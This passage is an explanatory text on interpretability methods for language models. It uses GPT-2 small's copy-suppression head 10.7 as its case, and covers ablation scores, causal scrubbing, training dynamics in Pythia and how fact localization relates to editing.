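The methods don't always agree this well. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) used the weights of heads in a large language model to score how strongly they suppress various relations, then compared the scores with the heads' actual outputs. For copying, the correlation was 0.97 when the heads received tokens without context and 0.71 with context. For mapping a noun to its pronoun, it fell from 0.92 to 0.34.

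### Looking at the cases where removal matters most

The weights don't show how often the model needs copy suppression. McDougall and colleagues replaced the head's contribution to the logits with its average and looked for the positions at which this raised the loss most. The top 5% accounted for half of the head's total benefit. They sampled from these and counted a case as copy suppression if it met three conditions:

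1. Before the head ran, the model's ten likeliest next tokens included one that was already in the text.
2. That token was one of the two to which the head attended most.
3. It was also one of the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

In the sample, 80% of cases met all three conditions. In one of them, a text about Adobe users with "easy-to-guess Adobe passwords", the head made a second "Adobe" less likely and so "passwords" more likely.

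Starting from the largest effects was sensible, because the head does very little at most positions in the text. But the sample includes only positions where the head helps, and over the whole text it hurt the prediction almost as often as it helped. That doesn't contradict the description, since the repeated word is sometimes the right one, but the 80% figure doesn't cover the positions where the head hurt the prediction.

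McDougall and colleagues also removed the head's direct and indirect paths separately. Most of the head's effect on the loss came through the direct path to the logits, so they could limit the next test to that path without missing the head's main role.

### Removing everything except the proposed function

Copy-suppression-preserving ablation is a keep-only test inside one head. It deletes whatever the head does that doesn't fit the description, and measures how much of the head's effect is left. For "All's fair in love and", the steps are:

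1. Split the head's output at "and" into one vector for each token in the text. Each vector is what the OV circuit writes for that token, multiplied by the attention weight.
2. Apply the unembedding to the residual stream partway through the model. This technique, the logit lens, gives the tokens that the model favours at that stage.
3. Rank the tokens in the text by how strongly the model favours them. Keep the vectors that come from the top 5%, and replace the others with their averages. Here, only the vector from "love" stays.
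4. Project that vector onto the unembedding direction of "love", and keep the result only if it lowers the logit of "love".
5. Put what remains in place of the head's real contribution to the logits, and measure the KL divergence from the full model's prediction.

If the unembedding direction of "love" were (1, 0) and the head wrote (−2, 1) after attending to it, step 4 would keep (−2, 0). The score compares the average divergence after this ablation, $\overline{D}_{\text{CSPA}}$, with the average after replacing the head's whole direct contribution by its mean, $\overline{D}_{\text{MA}}$:

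$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{CSPA}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{MA}}}$$

For head 10.7, the result was 76.9%. Limiting only which tokens the head can draw on (step 3) kept 95.2% of the effect, while limiting only what it can write (step 4) kept 81.1%, so most of the loss comes from limiting what the head writes.

The score is an average weighted toward positions where removing the head has a large effect. Suppose removing the head causes a divergence of 0.09 at one position and 0.01 at another, and the ablation causes 0.01 at both. The score is then 1 − 0.02/0.10, or 80%, although the description explains none of the effect at the second position. In the real data, the description explained 88.1% of the effect in the 1% of positions where the head mattered most.

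The percentage explained also depends on the measure. When McDougall and colleagues used the average change in the loss, the description explained 82%. When they used the size of the change at each position, so that improvements and harms couldn't cancel, it explained only 45%. One reason is that the head sometimes lowers the logit of a correct token that already has a very small probability, which can change the loss a lot while barely changing the KL divergence.

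They also ran the same test on the other heads in the last three layers. Head 10.7 scored highest, but many others scored above 50%, even though copy suppression isn't their function. Head 10.7's score of 76.9% should therefore be compared with those scores, not with zero. The weight readings and the sampled cases link the result to copy suppression in particular.

### What the remaining quarter may be

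Some of the missing effect is probably part of the same function. Step 4 keeps only the direction of the attended token, so it discards part of the head's effect on related words. For example, when the head attends to "prisons", the ablation keeps its effect on "prison" only to the extent that the two unembedding directions overlap.

Head 10.7 could also have a second job. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) looked at the ten features most closely tied to each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. All ten were closely related for only 14 heads, so the researchers estimate that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things. They used ablation to confirm this for head 10.2, which copies digits and also completes web addresses. Removing it damaged each task more than removing any other head in its layer did. Given the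 90% estimate, a second job for head 10.7 would be unsurprising, though the estimate rests on people's judgement of a small sample of features.

The biggest gap is in the head's attention, and the 76.9% score mostly doesn't reflect it. Steps 1 to 3 use the attention weights from the normal run, so they test which tokens the head attends to but not how it selects them. *All's Fair in Love and Love* names the query input as the main thing the researchers failed to understand.

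In a stricter test, McDougall and colleagues recomputed the attention using only the part of the stream that points along each token's unembedding. This kept 25% of the head's effect. They raised that to 61% by including the directions of related words and fitting two extra numbers for each token in the vocabulary. In most of the worst remaining failures, the head had attended mainly to a capitalised word, so they think these are still cases of copy suppression that their test misses. They don't know what the rest of the query represents.

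### Using the description to predict a new result

A good description should also predict the results of experiments that weren't used to find it. If head 10.7 suppresses whatever earlier layers are about to copy, then removing the name movers should leave it with nothing to suppress. It should then suppress "Mary" less, which would look like self-repair.

The result fits, since head 10.7 and head 11.10, which also suppresses copying, together account for 39% of the self-repair after that removal. McDougall and colleagues also replaced only what these two heads receive from the name movers with the name movers' output on sentences with other names. Head 10.7 had attended mainly to "Mary", but after the replacement its attention to the two names differed by only 0.08.

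Later work tested the description against a rival one from Ortu and colleagues, who had argued that heads 10.7 and 11.10 help GPT-2 recall facts by suppressing false statements in the prompt. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025), Campregher, Chen and colleagues first repeated that work with 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". GPT-2 gave the true answer on 412 of them, and on 5,274 when they multiplied the two heads' attention to the false word by ten.

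Both accounts fit the results so far. Campregher and colleagues then put the true answer in the first sentence. If the heads suppressed only falsehoods, strengthening them would then do no harm. But GPT-2 gave the true answer less than 90% of the time when they multiplied the heads' attention by five, and less than 70% when they multiplied it by ten. So the heads suppress copying whether or not the copied word is true.

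Even in the original improvement, much of the gain came from copying from elsewhere in the prompt. With the attention multiplied by ten, GPT-2 was right on 71% of prompts whose subject contains the answer and on 23% of the others.

The weights can't settle every part of the account. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a very different model in which two heads attend to the same tokens, one copying them and the other suppressing them. The weights look much like those in GPT-2, but the two heads work in parallel, so the suppressing head never receives the copying head's output and can't be responding to its prediction. The evidence that head 10.7 does respond to the name movers' predictions comes from replacing their outputs.

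### An order of work

Each step in the study of head 10.7 limited what the next one had to explain. A similar order suits most components:

1. Choose the behaviour, the measure and the prompts, and write down which results would count against the expected explanation.
2. Scan all the components, then ablate the top scorers and a random sample of the rest.
3. For a component that matters, sort the inputs by the effect of removing it and read the extreme cases at both ends. Form a description from these.
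4. Read the weights to see whether the component could do what the description claims, with a control for any simpler pattern that would give the same reading.
5. Check the reading against recorded activations on real text.
6. Ablate again with another replacement value, with the direct path alone, and with likely backups removed.
7. Delete everything except the described function and measure what is left. Give other components the same test.
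8. Find a rival description that fits all the results so far, and run the model on inputs for which the two give different predictions.

The order of the methods can change, and reading the weights has to come first when the inputs that matter are unknown, as with a backdoor. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) proposes five stages, with feature extraction before interventions, but Munigety ran the interventions first because they showed where to look for features. Munigety's experiments on GPT-2 small took about twenty minutes in total without a GPU, so there is little reason to skip a step in a model of that size.

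### When the methods disagree

Disagreements are common, and the likely explanations differ enough that one more experiment can often separate them.

| Results | Likely explanations | Next experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The weights show a clear function, but ablation has no effect | The right inputs are rare; other components do the same job; the replacement value preserves the contribution | Ablate on the inputs that activate the component most, then with likely backups removed, then with another replacement |
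| A part produces the behaviour alone, but the full model doesn't need it | The model has several mechanisms; quantities held fixed do some of the work; accuracy hides a smaller loss | Measure logits, compare the part's activations in both runs, and remove it together with the alternatives |
| The model needs a part, but its weights show nothing readable | The part works through later components; it uses information that isn't about single tokens; it has several jobs | Compare direct and total effects, decode in that layer's own coordinates, and find which changes to the input alter what the part carries |
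| Removing a part improves the behaviour | The part opposes this answer but helps elsewhere | Measure its effect on ordinary text |

A clear reading of a head's weights can be right even when ablating the head has no effect. Half of head 10.7's benefit comes from one position in twenty, so a short list of random prompts could easily miss it. The answer may also have several independent sources. *Summing Up the Facts* studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of" and found four mechanisms whose contributions add up to the answer, and any one of them may be too weak to produce it alone. Removing one could then lower the answer's logit without changing the answer.

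*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) gives a good example of a part that is enough but not needed. Dahiya and Blondin studied Pythia, a family of models with public copies saved throughout training, and found heads that suppress the repeated name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. In the model with 160 million parameters, they copied the trained weights of one such head into an early version that usually chose the wrong name, and accuracy rose from 0.317 to 0.687. But in the finished model, accuracy was still 0.78 when they replaced the same head's output with its average.

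The conflict largely disappears when both tests are measured by logit difference. Replacing the head lowered the logit difference from 3.79 to about 1.13, a loss of 70%, so the finished model relies heavily on the head but has enough margin to get most answers right without it. The transplant closed only 35% of the gap between the early and finished models. The head is a large part of the mechanism in both tests, but it would be an overstatement to call it "sufficient" based on the transplant or "unnecessary" based on the replacement.

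Munigety found a similar pattern with sparse autoencoder features that respond to particular names. Ablating one feature lowered the logit of its name by about 0.7, but GPT-2 small was still correct on 98% of prompts when fifteen were ablated together. Here the most likely explanation is that the information is also present elsewhere, since the fifteen features accounted for only 31% of the variance in the activations.

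Changing the input can show what information a model uses when the weights don't make it readable. Wang and colleagues knew that some early heads in the Mary and John circuit send later heads a signal about the position of the repeated name, but they couldn't work out what it was. Kissane and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of the attention layers and ablated the features one at a time. Three features in layer 5 mattered, and all seemed to respond to whether the repeated name had first appeared before or after the word "and".

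They tested this idea without the autoencoders, by replacing the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 with those from altered prompts. When the altered prompts had new names and extra text that shifted every position, but had the repeated name on the same side of "and", the model kept 93% of its logit difference relative to removing those outputs. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it kept 43%. A table of tokens would not have shown this signal, because it depends on a name's position relative to another word.

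A part whose removal improves the behaviour is easy to mislabel. Munigety inserted head outputs from one sentence into a run on a sentence with other names, and the output of head 10.7 pushed the result away from the first sentence's answer. Copy suppression would produce this result, because the head's OV circuit lowers the score of whatever token it attends to. Munigety calls 10.7 a backup head, but a backup for the name movers would raise the correct name's score.

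### Testing a hypothesis about a whole mechanism

The evidence on head 10.7 concerns one component. A hypothesis about a circuit also states what each connection carries, and single ablations can support every piece of it while leaving open whether the pieces work together as described. Causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests the complete hypothesis. (The score for head 10.7 was inspired by the one they used.)

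The researcher first writes down which components matter and which property of the input each one's output depends on. For the name movers, this might be "which name occurs only once". The test then replaces each component's output with its output on another input that has the same property, such as a sentence in which "Mary" again occurs once but the place, the object and the order of the names are different. The components that feed into it get the same treatment, each with its own choice of input, and everything that the hypothesis calls irrelevant gets its value from a random input. If the hypothesis is right, the model should still prefer "Mary". With $L$ as the average loss, the score is

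$$\text{recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

where $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss when the prediction comes from an unrelated input. If that is 5, the full model's loss is 1 and the loss after scrubbing is 2, the score is 75%.

A low score shows that the hypothesis leaves out something the model uses on these inputs, although the replaced values can also put the model in a state it never normally reaches. A high score is weaker evidence, because false hypotheses can also pass. When Scheurer and colleagues tried the method in 2023 on small artificial examples whose true structure they knew, some false hypotheses passed because improvements on some inputs cancelled losses on others. The method also can't distinguish between two hypotheses that allow the same replacements, and a hypothesis that calls everything relevant always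 passes because it allows no replacements.

### Explaining why a component exists

A finished model also contains little evidence about why training produced a component. McDougall and colleagues offer three possible reasons for head 10.7. It may keep the model from being overconfident, it may correct a habit of copying that the model learned earlier, or it may undo a side effect of sharing one matrix between embedding and unembedding. Removing the head's direct effect turns GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to underconfident, but that change could be a by-product of either of the other two reasons.

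The saved copies of Pythia provide better evidence. Early in training, the 160-million-parameter model chose the wrong name in about two thirds of the sentences. Dahiya and Blondin found that a set of heads was already copying the repeated name to the output by then. The head that later suppresses this name gave it less than 1% of its attention. A thousand training steps later, as accuracy recovered, the head gave it 85%.

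This order fits the idea that suppression corrects earlier copying. The shared matrix can't be the whole explanation either, because the Pythia models don't share one and still contain suppressing heads, though weaker ones. But Dahiya and Blondin point out that the training data could also have determined the order. To test that, researchers would have to change how copying develops during training and see whether suppression changes with it.

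### Finding a fact and editing it

The place where a model stores a fact may not be the best place to change it. In 2022, Meng and colleagues worked on the assumption that the two are the same. They disrupted the subject of a sentence, restored activations one at a time, and found that restoring those of certain middle MLP layers brought the fact back. They then changed facts by editing the weights of such a layer.

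In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested the assumption. For each fact, they compared how strongly the restoration test implicated a layer with how well editing that layer worked. The two were almost unrelated. Which layer was edited predicted success far better than the restoration test did, even in the one version of the editing task where the test had some predictive value.

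The two experiments measure different things. Restoration shows which activations carry the fact in a normal run. An edit only has to write a new association into the residual stream before later layers use it, and edits at many layers can do that.

Later work has qualified this result but hasn't restored the original assumption. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo and colleagues analyzed the mechanism in more detail to locate the components that look up a fact. Edits to those components held up better when the researchers changed the format of the question or tried to teach the model the old fact again. Wang and Veitch (2025) showed that well-chosen edits at random places in a model could work as well as training the whole model, so an edit's success isn't good evidence that it targeted the right location.

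Anyone who wants to change a model's behaviour therefore has to test the change itself, including on inputs where it should have no effect. In the experiment by Campregher and colleagues, strengthening heads 10.7 and 11.10 corrected thousands of false answers but also did damage that showed up only on prompts that already contained the truth.
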